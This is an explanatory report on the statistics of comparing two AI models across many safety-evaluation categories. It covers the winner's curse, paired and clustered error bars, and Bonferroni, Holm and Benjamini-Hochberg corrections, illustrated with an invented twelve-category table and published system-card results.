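# Empirical Bayes shrinkage and the winner's curse in comparisons of AI models across many safety categories

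## Why the largest of many safety differences is overstated

In statistics, the winner's curse is the tendency of a result chosen for being the largest to overstate its true value. It arises when people measure many things with some error and then focus on the most extreme one. AI developers do this when they release a model, compare it with its predecessor on many safety categories, and then discuss the categories where the two differ most. One of several competing remedies, empirical Bayes shrinkage, moves every measured difference towards a common value, and moves the noisier ones further.

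### What a safety comparison measures

A category is one area of a safety evaluation, such as self-harm or fraud, with its own prompts or scenarios. The developer gives the same prompts to the old model and the new one. A judge model, which is a language model used for grading, then marks each response as harmful or harmless. The observed difference for a category is the new model's rate of harmful responses minus the old model's, so a positive number means that the new model looks worse. Developers publish these results in system cards, the documents that report a model's safety and capability tests at release.

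The developer wants to know how the model will respond to all the prompts of a given kind that users might write, not just those in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The true difference between two models is the difference the developer would measure with unlimited prompts of the same kind. The observed difference departs from it by chance, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two causes: a different draw of prompts might have suited one model better, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try.

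The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. Miller computes it by subtracting the old model's score from the new model's score on each prompt, dividing the variance of these differences by the number of prompts, and taking the square root. Using four times as many prompts therefore halves the standard error. Giving both models the same prompts also reduces it, because prompts that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels in the subtraction. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. If the developer repeated the test many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference, provided that the developer chose the category before seeing any results.

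### A constructed example

The numbers below are invented so that every method can use the same table. The table has twelve categories, A to L, each with 200 shared prompts and a standard error of 2 percentage points.

| Category | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed difference (points) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | -1 | -1 | -2 | -2 | -2 |

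The mean of the twelve differences is 1 point. In category A, the new model gave 14 more harmful responses than the old one, out of 200. A standard error of 2 points corresponds to the two models receiving different verdicts on about 16 of the 200 prompts in a category (√16 / 200 = 2%).

The example ignores two complications. Categories in real tables differ in their number of prompts, and so in their standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are inadequate for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and 200 prompts is near that threshold.

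The 95% interval for category A runs from 3.1 to 10.9 points. Someone who had planned from the start to look only at A could take 7 points as a fair estimate. But the reader is looking at A because its measured difference was the largest, so 7 points probably overstates the true difference.

### How selection turns noise into overstatement

Each observed difference is a sum:

observed difference = true difference + noise

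Noise in any one category averages zero over repeated tests, so each observed difference is right on average, but the largest of several tends to be too high. Suppose two categories each have a true difference of 3 points, and noise adds or subtracts 2 points with equal chance. The observed differences are then equally likely to be 5 and 5, 5 and 1, 1 and 5, or 1 and 1. Each category averages 3, but the larger of the two differences is 5 in three outcomes and 1 in the fourth, so it averages 4. With twelve such categories, the largest is 5 unless noise subtracts 2 points in all twelve, which has a 1 in 4,096 chance.

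*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives the general argument. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The paper also points out that overstatement can be measured against the chosen category's own true difference or against the largest true difference, and that the two measures differ when the true differences are unequal. Suppose the true differences in the toy case are 4 and 2, with the same noise. The larger observed difference then averages 4.5. The category that produces it has a true difference of 3.5 on average, because the wrong category comes out on top one time in four. The overstatement is therefore 1 point by the first measure and half a point by the second. The first is usually the relevant one for a safety table, since a developer who writes about the fraud category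 is making a claim about that category.

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions for oil leases. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) recounts that three Atlantic Richfield engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first discussed the effect in 1971. Many companies estimate the value of the same tract, and the highest bidder wins it. That bidder tends to be a company whose experts guessed too high.

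### How large the overstatement gets

Real noise varies in size, and for averages over many prompts it roughly follows a bell curve. Suppose the new model is as safe as the old one in every category, so all twelve true differences in the example are zero. The largest observed difference is then the largest of twelve independent draws of noise, which is on average 1.63 standard errors, or about 3.3 points. A developer comparing two equally safe models would typically find a category in which the new one looked more than 3 points worse.

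When every true difference is zero, the average largest difference is the standard error times a multiplier that depends only on the number of categories. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) defines this multiplier as the expected maximum of K independent standard normal variables, where K is here the number of categories. The table gives the average largest difference in points, assuming that the standard error is 2 points at 200 prompts and changes only with the number of prompts.

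| Categories | Multiplier | 800 prompts each (standard error 1) | 200 prompts each (standard error 2) | 50 prompts each (standard error 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Increasing the number of categories from 12 to 100 raises the multiplier by only about half, whereas cutting the prompts per category from 200 to 50 doubles the overstatement. In practice, more categories often mean fewer prompts in each, because a developer has a fixed number of prompts to divide among them. If the example's 2,400 prompts were spread over 24 categories instead of 12, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the largest difference would average 5.5 points. With six categories, the largest difference would average 1.8 points.

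All of this assumes that the true differences are zero, which fits category A poorly. If the two models were equally safe, the largest difference would be 7 points or more in only about three tables in a thousand. So the new model is very probably worse in category A, but how much worse is uncertain.

Whatever the true differences are, the average overstatement cannot exceed the 3.3 points found in the zero case, because the noise in the chosen category cannot exceed the largest of the twelve noises. How far below 3.3 points it falls depends on how close the other categories' true differences are to the largest. In the toy case, true differences of 8 and 2 would remove the curse entirely, since noise of 2 points could never put the wrong category on top. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) state in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the bias is generally worst when there are many close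 competitors.

Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report the average overstatement for a choice among three options. It is 0.85 standard errors when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard error apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. Their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two because of a simulation error, which made the overstatement seem to shrink much faster than it does.

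Selecting the largest difference makes its confidence interval unreliable, as well as its estimate. If all twelve true differences are zero, the 95% interval around the largest observed difference misses the true value in about 26% of tables, instead of the intended 5%.

Direct measurements of this effect in AI evaluation come from leaderboards, where the selection is among models rather than safety categories. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top score on each of 14 benchmarks overstates the leader's ability by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the paper attributes 0.9 points of that score to selection. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

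In their most persuasive check, which needs little theory, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. The error would be smaller on a full leaderboard, because half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one. These figures don't carry over to a safety table with other prompts and other noise, but the mechanism does. Xu and colleagues also describe the reverse effect, in which scores near the bottom of a ranking come out too low. In a safety table, the largest apparent improvements are at the bottom, so noise exaggerates those too.

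### Three kinds of selection

The selection rule used so far is the simplest one, which is to report the largest observed difference. This rule always produces a finding, even when the two models are identical, and it is biased because it picks the largest of many noisy estimates, one per category.

Unlike picking the largest difference, reporting every difference that passes a threshold can exaggerate even when there is only one category. A developer might report each category in which the new model looks worse by more than 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points in the example. Categories A and B pass, and C does not. If a category's true difference is 2 points, it passes only when noise adds at least 1.9 points. This happens about 17% of the time, and the observed difference then averages 5 points, two and a half times the true value. The threshold mainly exaggerates modest differences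 that pass because of noise. It would hardly distort a true difference of 10 points, which would almost always pass.

The last kind of selection, choosing what to discuss in the text, follows no fixed rule, so nobody can calculate the bias it introduces. The developer might write a paragraph about category A, and then another about F because someone on the team has a plausible explanation for it. Benjamini (2020), in *Selective Inference*, considers the similar habit of picking results for a paper's abstract to be probably the most common form of selection in science. One of his cases is a study of influenza vaccination in pregnancy and autism in the child. The study assessed eight associations, and its abstract singled out the first trimester as the only period in which vaccination was associated with a raised risk. The 95% interval supported this claim, but the claim was no longer supported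 after adjustment for the number of associations.

Benjamini accepts highlighting because readers want the main findings quickly, but he objects that researchers often don't adjust for the selection. They have learned to adjust when there are thousands of candidates, and skip it most when there are dozens or hundreds. A safety table with a few dozen categories falls in that range. If the developer prints the whole table, readers can see all twelve rows that A was picked from and make an allowance, which they can't do if they see only the paragraphs on A and F.

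### The rival answers

Statisticians disagree about what to do with a table like this one. The simplest approach is to judge each category by its own error bar and ignore the number of categories. An analyst can instead control false alarms across the whole table. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) does this for 15 pairwise comparisons of language models, of which five looked significant before the correction and three after it. Shrinkage, whether by empirical Bayes or by a fuller hierarchical model, moves all the differences towards a common value, by an amount estimated from the same data. An analyst can also deal only with the selected difference, either by correcting it or by measuring it again on fresh items. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out items in this way for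 benchmarks that developers have also used for tuning. Finally, a safety team may give the worst category priority whatever the averages suggest, because it considers a missed harm worse than a false alarm.

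## Judging each category by its own error bar

The simplest way to read a table of safety differences is to go row by row and flag every category whose 95% interval excludes zero. In the constructed example, an analyst who does this flags two of the twelve categories, A and B, as regressions. B barely qualifies, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.9 points.

### The case for leaving the intervals alone

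The classic defence of this practice comes from epidemiology. Rothman (1990), in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, argues that routine adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis", that chance is the first explanation to consider for everything in the data. Empirical research starts from the opposite premise, that nature follows regular laws which observation can uncover. When some effects are real, an adjustment that prevents false alarms also hides real findings. Rothman would rather scientists follow some wrong leads than miss important ones.

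The argument suits safety tables well. Two models with different training almost certainly have at least a small true difference in every category. Missing a regression is also worse than raising a false alarm, because the regression reaches users, while the false alarm may only add a few days of testing.

Adjustment also makes a regression harder to flag as a developer tests more categories. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of categories. With the example's standard error of 2 points, this raises the threshold for a flag from 3.9 points to 5.7 in a table of 12 categories, and to 6.2 in a table of 24. A 6-point regression on fraud would then count against a developer who tested 12 categories but not against one who tested 24. This is a bad rule for system cards, because developers write their own and could dismiss regressions by adding categories.

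Another argument for judging each category by its own error bar is that different teams are responsible for different categories. A child-safety team has to decide whether the new model needs more work on child safety, and the number of tests the fraud team ran has no bearing on that decision. If the child-safety team reads its own row at every release, whatever the row shows, its 95% intervals will contain the true difference 95% of the time.

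### How developers read their own tables

Anthropic interprets its results this way in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September. It tested single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the new model's responses were harmless, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. It also ran multi-turn tests, in which a simulated user gradually steers a conversation towards harm. In those tests, it singles out tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism as areas where the new model did worse than Claude Mythos 5, a model from June.

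Policy experts also read transcripts in each domain, and what they find sometimes matters more than the rate. On suicide and self-harm, the share of appropriate multi-turn conversations rose from 54% for Mythos 5 to 60% for the new model. The experts nevertheless found that the new model tended to implicitly validate self-harm as a way of coping, and Anthropic changed the system prompt of its consumer app before launch. An error bar, adjusted or not, would not have revealed this tendency. On illegal substances, the transcripts made the result look less serious, because many responses the grader marked as harmful actively discouraged drug use.

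This is good evidence that reading transcripts is useful, but weaker evidence that the rates can be trusted, because the experts read conversations from the same test that produced the rates. If one category had an unusual number of bad conversations by chance, the experts will find real failures in them and describe them accurately, but the category will still look worse than it is.

Anthropic's largest table comes from an automated audit. An investigator model probes the new model in about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and a judge model scores the sessions. The card defines 60 measures, from cooperation with fraud to warmth, and the charts show average scores with 95% intervals. If two models behaved identically, an analyst who tested the difference on each measure at the 95% level would find three significant differences on average, even if the measures were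 correlated.

An exchange in the card shows how the row-by-row rule affects what gets discussed. Anthropic prompted Mythos 5 to review a draft of the alignment assessment against internal discussions. One of the model's reservations was that the draft omitted a "borderline, within-noise audit observation" on sensitive content. Anthropic replied that it had left the observation out because it was within noise. That rule is defensible, but Anthropic doesn't apply it everywhere. Its text reports the self-harm rates of 60% and 54%, and the difference between them is also within noise. Including only significant results in the text is also the threshold selection that exaggerates modest differences.

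OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model generally performed better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on disallowed requests that combine text and images, while "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". It mentions statistical significance only for the regression, not for the improvements. Neither company mentions adjusting for the number of comparisons when discussing these results. An adjustment would have made the hate regression even easier to dismiss, which supports Rothman's side of the argument.

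### Paired and clustered standard errors

Judging each category separately depends entirely on its error bar, so the error bar has to be right. Miller's paper, written at Anthropic, gives the usual method for calculating error bars in AI evaluations.

Category A shows how much pairing matters. Suppose that 10 of its 200 prompts draw a harmful response from both models, 15 from the new model only and 1 from the old model only. The new model's rate is then 12.5% and the old model's is 5.5%, with standard errors of 2.3 and 1.6 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, the analyst would square these two numbers, add them and take the square root, which gives 2.8 points. Because the prompts are shared, the formula has another term:

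SE(difference)² = SE(new)² + SE(old)² − 2 × r × SE(new) × SE(old)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. In the example, r is 0.57, which lowers the standard error to 1.9 points, rounded to 2. Miller found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular evaluations. An analyst who ignored the pairing would need a difference of about 5.6 points to flag a category, and would miss category B.

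Clustering, by contrast, usually widens the error bar. The formula above assumes that the prompts are independent draws, but evaluations often contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or one request in several languages. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. To compute it, the analyst adds up the items' deviations from the overall average within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, divides by the square of the number of items, and takes the square root. The result is close to the ordinary standard error when the items in a cluster are unrelated, because their deviations largely cancel, and larger when they tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the ordinary ones on some popular evaluations.

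Anthropic's new test of influence operations has this structure, with 16 scenarios, such as creating networks of fictitious citizens or profiling dissidents, and 10 conversations per scenario. In an extreme case, a model behaves well in every conversation of eight scenarios and badly in every conversation of the other eight, so it scores 50%. Treating the 160 conversations as independent gives a standard error of 4 percentage points. In the clustered calculation, each conversation deviates from the average by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the deviations within each scenario sum to 5 or -5, and the standard error is 12.5 percentage points. This is the same as for 16 independent conversations, because the other nine in each scenario add no information.

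Real conversations from one scenario will agree less often than that. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the 160 conversations would carry as much information as 29 independent ones. Running 100 conversations per scenario instead of 10 would raise this only to 32, so a developer who wants more precision needs more scenarios. The ordinary error bar would be correct if only these 16 scenarios mattered, but the test is meant to predict behaviour in scenarios it doesn't include.

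This problem affects the automated audit much less. The audit has about two sessions per scenario, so clustering can widen its intervals by at most about 40%.

### Small samples and rates near 100%

Safety results are often close to perfect, and the usual interval is unreliable there even when the items are independent. On single harmful requests about elections, the new Claude model gave a harmless response to 299 of 300 prompts. Anthropic reports this as 99.67% (± 0.66%), an interval that reaches 100.33%. Where a model failed on none of the 300 prompts, the table shows 100% and no interval, because the usual formula estimates noise from the variation in the responses and there was none. Yet a model with a true failure rate of 1% would have a one in twenty chance of a perfect score.

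Bowyer and colleagues identify both faults, impossible values and zero-width intervals, and show that the usual error bars are generally too narrow on small evaluations. The replacements they recommend include Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, with the noise computed separately for each rate. For 299 successes in 300, it runs from 98.1% to 99.9%.

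Small numbers also matter for category B in the constructed example. It has 200 prompts, but only the roughly 16 on which the two models received different verdicts help show which model is safer. A difference of 4 points means that the new model alone failed on 12 of these and the old model alone on 4. If the models were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed on any of these prompts, and a split at least this uneven would occur 7.7% of the time. B therefore misses the usual 5% threshold by this exact test, while the normal approximation puts it just inside, at 4.6%. Because the exact test is conservative, B is best treated as borderline. Category A meets the threshold under both methods.

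### Two published comparisons

Anthropic's multi-turn results give each model's rate with a margin of error. These margins appear to be 95% intervals, since the ± 0.66 for one failure in 300 is about two standard errors. If the two models' results were independent, the margin of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the squared margins. The table below converts the rates to this report's convention, in which a positive difference means that the new model looks worse. Its last column gives the true difference that would have an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

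| Category | New model, appropriate | Mythos 5, appropriate | Observed difference (points) | 95% interval | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 84% (± 6) | 89% (± 5) | 5 | -2.8 to 12.8 | 11 |
| Self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 54% (± 14) | -6 | -25.8 to 13.8 | 28 |

Anthropic describes the child-safety result as within the margin of error and the self-harm result as comparable. Both intervals include zero, so neither description is wrong, but "comparable" is easy to misread as "about the same". The self-harm test could easily have missed a regression of 20 points. Its margin of 14 points is what 50 independent conversations would give. If those conversations came from a handful of scenarios, as in the influence-operations test, the real uncertainty is larger.

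The child-safety regression might be significant. The calculation above ignores correlation between the two models, and with correlation r the squared margin is 61 − 60r. At r = 0.5 the margin is 5.6 points and the interval still includes zero. Above r = 0.6 the margin is smaller than the observed difference of 5 points, and the regression becomes significant. Miller's range for popular evaluations includes correlations above and below 0.6, although conversations with a simulated user may correlate less than fixed questions do. Readers therefore can't tell from the models' separate margins whether the regression is significant. Developers could resolve this by publishing the paired difference and its standard error, which they can compute from data they already have.

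The same tables show roughly how much noise to expect. The Fable and Mythos versions of a release are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic ran these tests with the production safeguards off, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should have scored alike. They scored 88% and 89% on child safety, 58% and 54% on self-harm, and 88% and 93% on election integrity. The 5-point gap on election integrity is as large as the gap between the new model and Mythos 5 on child safety.

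### When the category was chosen because it stood out

Even a correctly computed 95% interval has 95% coverage only for a category chosen before seeing the results. That rate is calculated over all the tables chance could have produced, including those in which the category looked unremarkable, which a reader who looks only at flagged categories never sees.

The next table shows what happens when the analyst reports a single category only if its interval lies entirely above zero. The category has a standard error of 2 points.

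| True difference (points) | Chance of a flag | Average observed difference when flagged | Flagged intervals that contain the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 4.7 | 0% |
| 1 | 7% | 4.8 | 65% |
| 2 | 17% | 5.0 | 85% |
| 4 | 52% | 5.5 | 95% |
| 6 | 85% | 6.5 | 97% |

The interval is reliable when the true difference is large, which may be true of category A, at 7 points, but it is unreliable when the true difference is small. Readers can't detect this problem from the observed difference, because flagged categories with true differences of 0, 1 and 2 points all have observed differences of about 5 points on average.

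Rothman can fairly dismiss the first row, since a true difference of exactly zero is implausible. But the rows for 1 and 2 points involve real regressions, of the size one would expect between successive versions of a model, and the problem there is that the estimates overstate them. Rothman objects to procedures that treat chance as the default explanation and require stronger evidence before flagging anything. That objection has much less force against a method that takes the regression as real and estimates its size.

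The argument from the division of labour has a similar limit. The child-safety team's intervals are valid if it reports its row at every release. If it reports the row to management only when the result is significant, management sees the numbers in the table above, even though the team looked at only one category. Readers of a system card are usually in management's position, because the text directs them to the categories that came out worse.

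A developer can keep the simple interval valid for some categories by naming them before the test, for instance those where the previous model was weak or training has changed. Flags in the other categories are then leads in Rothman's sense, worth following up, but the observed difference is a poor estimate of the true difference.

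## Controlling false alarms across the whole table

If two models are equally safe in every category and an analyst tests twelve independent categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Some of these false alarms are apparent improvements, and the chance of at least one apparent regression is 26%. A company that held back a release whenever any category showed a significant regression would therefore hold back about a quarter of its harmless updates. For this reason, statisticians who correct for multiple comparisons think the error guarantee should cover the whole table.

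Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, explains that analysts can sometimes treat detailed questions separately, but usually they combine the answers into a general picture. The procedure then has to take all the questions into account together. The child-safety team from the previous section asks a separate question, while a reader who scans a system card to find out where the new model got worse is forming a general picture.

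### Bonferroni and Holm

The methods start from a p-value for each category. This is the probability of observing a difference at least as large as the one measured, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. In the constructed example, the p-values are 0.0005 for A, 0.046 for B and 0.13 for C.

The simple correction mentioned earlier, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With twelve comparisons, it flags a category if its p-value is below 0.0042. Each category then has at most a 0.42% chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm among all the comparisons, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of these chances, which is 5%. This limit holds whether or not the categories are independent.

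Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer categories:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/12, and flag its category if the p-value is no larger.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/11, the one after with 0.05/10, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and flag nothing further.

The looser thresholds still keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. If m of the twelve true differences are zero, then when the procedure first reaches one of those m categories, it has flagged only categories with real differences. At least m categories are still untested, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of those m categories has a p-value below 0.05/m by luck is at most 5%.

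The gain from using Holm's procedure instead of Bonferroni depends on how many large differences the table contains. In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects are zero, four are six standard errors and two are three standard errors. Bonferroni detects both of the three-standard-error effects 44% of the time, and Holm's procedure detects both 57% of the time. In the constructed example, only A is rejected before B is tested, so B faces a threshold of 0.0045 instead of 0.0042. The difference B would need for significance falls from 5.73 points to 5.68.

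Rothman rejects chance as the default explanation. One answer to him is to test whether a difference is large enough to matter. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of exactly zero, while still controlling the error rate. After a Bonferroni correction, category A's regression is significantly larger than 1 point (adjusted p = 0.016) but not significantly larger than 2 points (adjusted p = 0.07).

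### The false discovery rate

Under a family-wise guarantee, one false alarm among ten flags counts as much as one false alarm on its own. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argue that this is often stricter than people need. The guarantee suits a decision that a single error would overturn, such as choosing one treatment from those that look better than the standard. For other problems, they propose limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The share counts as zero when nothing is flagged.

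Their procedure also starts by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. The analyst compares the first with 1 × 0.05/12, the second with 2 × 0.05/12, and so on up to the twelfth, which is compared with 0.05. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold and flags that category and every category ranked before it, including any whose p-values were above their own thresholds.

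An analyst who flags every category with a p-value up to category B's 0.0455 should expect at most 12 × 0.0455, or 0.55, false alarms. That rule flags two categories, A and B, so the estimated share of false alarms is 0.55/2, or 27%. The procedure chooses the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below 5%.

The next table gives adjusted p-values, meaning the smallest error rate at which each method would flag the category.

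| Category | Observed difference (points) | p-value | Holm-adjusted | Benjamini-Hochberg-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| B | 4 | 0.046 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| C | 3 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Both methods easily flag A, but neither flags B, which the row-by-row rule had flagged. B is not close to being flagged, and would need a difference of about 5.3 points under Benjamini-Hochberg.

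The two methods can also disagree. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyse a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, which made 15 comparisons of events after treatment. The trial's report stressed a reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.0033, so it flags three other results but not this one. The reduction in deaths has the fourth-smallest p-value, so the new procedure compares it with 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013, and flags it.

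In one of their motivating problems, which closely resembles a safety table, researchers compare two treatments in many subgroups of patients and make a separate recommendation for each subgroup. Benjamini and Hochberg think the researchers should accept a fixed proportion of errors to find more real differences. The proportion needn't be 5%. In *Selective inference in complex research*, Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli (2009) note that each discovery in a screening study leads to costly follow-up, and that researchers may sometimes choose a higher rate. A safety team with time to investigate could accept 30%, and would then flag B as well as A.

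The Benjamini-Hochberg method also partly addresses the complaint that developers could dismiss regressions by adding categories. If the table had twelve more rows with the same differences, B's Holm-adjusted p-value would rise from 0.50 to 1, but its Benjamini-Hochberg value would stay at 0.27. Developers could still dismiss regressions by adding categories in which nothing changed, which would raise B's Benjamini-Hochberg value to about 0.55.

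The drawback is that whether a category is flagged depends on the other rows. If ten categories had differences as large as A's, B would rank eleventh and face a threshold of 0.0458. Its p-value of 0.0455 would then be just low enough for a flag, even though the evidence about B had not changed. A team responsible only for B would find this hard to accept, and a guarantee about flags on average is of little use to that team.

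### Intervals for the whole table

Simultaneous intervals show how large each difference might be, which flags do not. They also extend the family-wise guarantee to sizes. In 95% of tables, all twelve intervals contain their true differences. A reader can therefore pick any row after seeing the results, and the interval for that row still has at least 95% coverage. The Bonferroni version multiplies the standard error by 2.86 instead of 1.96, so the interval for A widens from 3.1–10.9 points to 1.3–12.7. Holm points out that his procedure cannot produce narrower intervals than these.

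Resampling can narrow the intervals when the comparisons are correlated. In a standard version, called max-T, the analyst draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, and recalculates every difference. The analyst then measures how many standard errors each difference has moved from its original value and records the largest movement. After thousands of repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest movements becomes the multiplier for every interval. When differences tend to move together, the largest movement is smaller on average, and so the multiplier is smaller too. For twelve comparisons, the multiplier would be 2.86 if they were independent, about 2.77 if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, and about 2.4 if every pair had a correlation of 0.9.

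A safety table with separate prompts for each category gains almost nothing from this, because chance errors in one set of prompts are unrelated to those in another. Anthropic's automated audit is a better candidate, because one session that goes badly may affect many of its measures at once.

Another, weaker requirement is that the intervals for the selected results be right on average. Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced this criterion in 2005 as the false coverage rate, the expected share of the reported intervals that miss their true values. Ordinary intervals can fail this criterion after selection. In a simulation of 400,000 estimates, Benjamini and colleagues found that ordinary 95% intervals covered 94.9% of the true values overall, but only 6 of the 58 whose estimates the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure had selected.

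To control the false coverage rate at 5%, an analyst who selects R of m results gives each an interval with coverage 1 − R × 0.05/m. If the developer selects only A, A gets the Bonferroni interval. If it selects A and B, each gets a 99.2% interval, and A's runs from 1.7 to 12.3 points. If it selects six categories including A, A's interval runs from 2.5 to 11.5 points, and if it selects all twelve, A gets the ordinary 95% interval.

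A's interval gets narrower as the developer selects more categories, even if nothing about A changes. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) objects that this gives analysts an incentive to select as many results as possible. A more serious weakness for system cards is that the guarantee is an average over the selected results. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) finds that such intervals cover the highest-ranked results too rarely and make up for it by covering the middling ones too often. *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* (2024) warns that the guarantee may not hold after a second selection. A developer makes one by flagging six categories and then writing mainly about the largest.

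The intervals can also be wider than necessary, as *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) found in a simulation comparing them with Bayesian intervals for the same selected cases. For results that pass a threshold in one direction, Frostig and Benjamini (2025), in *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals*, keep roughly the adjusted limit on the side nearer zero and the ordinary limit on the far side. For A, this would give an interval of about 1.3 to 10.9 points, centred near 6 instead of 7.

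### Corrections in language-model evaluation

Work on language models has mostly applied these methods to several models on one test. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models, correction reduced the number of significant pairs from five to three. Mandujano Reyes also simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs, so any significant difference was a false alarm. At least one false alarm occurred in 19.2% of runs without a correction and in 4.2% with Bonferroni. If the six tests had been independent, the uncorrected rate would have been 26.5%. The actual rate was lower because the comparisons overlap, so a model that gets lucky looks better than all three others at once.

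Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for such tests, applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, were not significant, and all had the same adjusted p-value of 0.065. The values are tied because Holm's procedure stops at the first failure, so a category or pair with a larger unadjusted p-value cannot have a smaller adjusted value than the one that failed.

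This result depends on the choice of correction and test. By the usual formula for two separate samples, the three gaps have p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, so each would be significant on its own. Holm multiplies the smallest by three, because three pairs remain at that step, and gets 0.052, just above the 0.05 cutoff. Benjamini-Hochberg would flag all 36 pairs, since even the largest p-value is below 0.05. Chandrahas had only the models' overall scores and could not pair their answers question by question, so at most three gaps would fail a paired test.

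*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) has the broadest comparison. It tests eleven correction strategies, including no correction, on simulated scores for 3 to 20 models. The next table shows some of the results for pass-or-fail scores, where power is the share of runs in which the strategy found the truly best model significantly different from every other model.

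| Method | At least one false alarm | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

Romano-Wolf is a stepwise form of max-T, and Arawjo recommends it for tests with at least 30 items. For smaller tests, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which improves on Holm's by using logical links between the comparisons. For example, if models 1 and 2 are equal and models 2 and 3 are equal, then models 1 and 3 must be too. Benjamini-Hochberg has the most power but a weaker guarantee. Its low false-alarm figure comes from runs with no real differences, where its guarantee is the same as the family-wise one. The family-wise methods in the table differ in power by less than two points, so a developer loses little by using the simplest.

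These recommendations need adjusting for safety tables, which compare two models on many categories. The hypotheses for different categories, such as fraud and self-harm, are logically unrelated, so Shaffer's procedure reduces to Holm's. Romano-Wolf's advantage also depends on correlation between the tests, which using separate prompts for each category removes. The 46% figure for independent tests is therefore a reasonable estimate for twelve safety categories, but it would be too high for comparisons among models that share questions.

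Resampling is also least reliable on data that look like safety results. In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail scores with real differences between models, all the max-T intervals contained their true values in only 78% of runs with 15 items. The figure was 95% with 100 items, but in the worst single setting it was 3%. Arawjo advises against Romano-Wolf when any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. Anthropic's election test falls below that threshold, with one harmful response in 300. Holm's procedure with exact p-values is the safer default for most safety tables.

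### The size of what gets flagged

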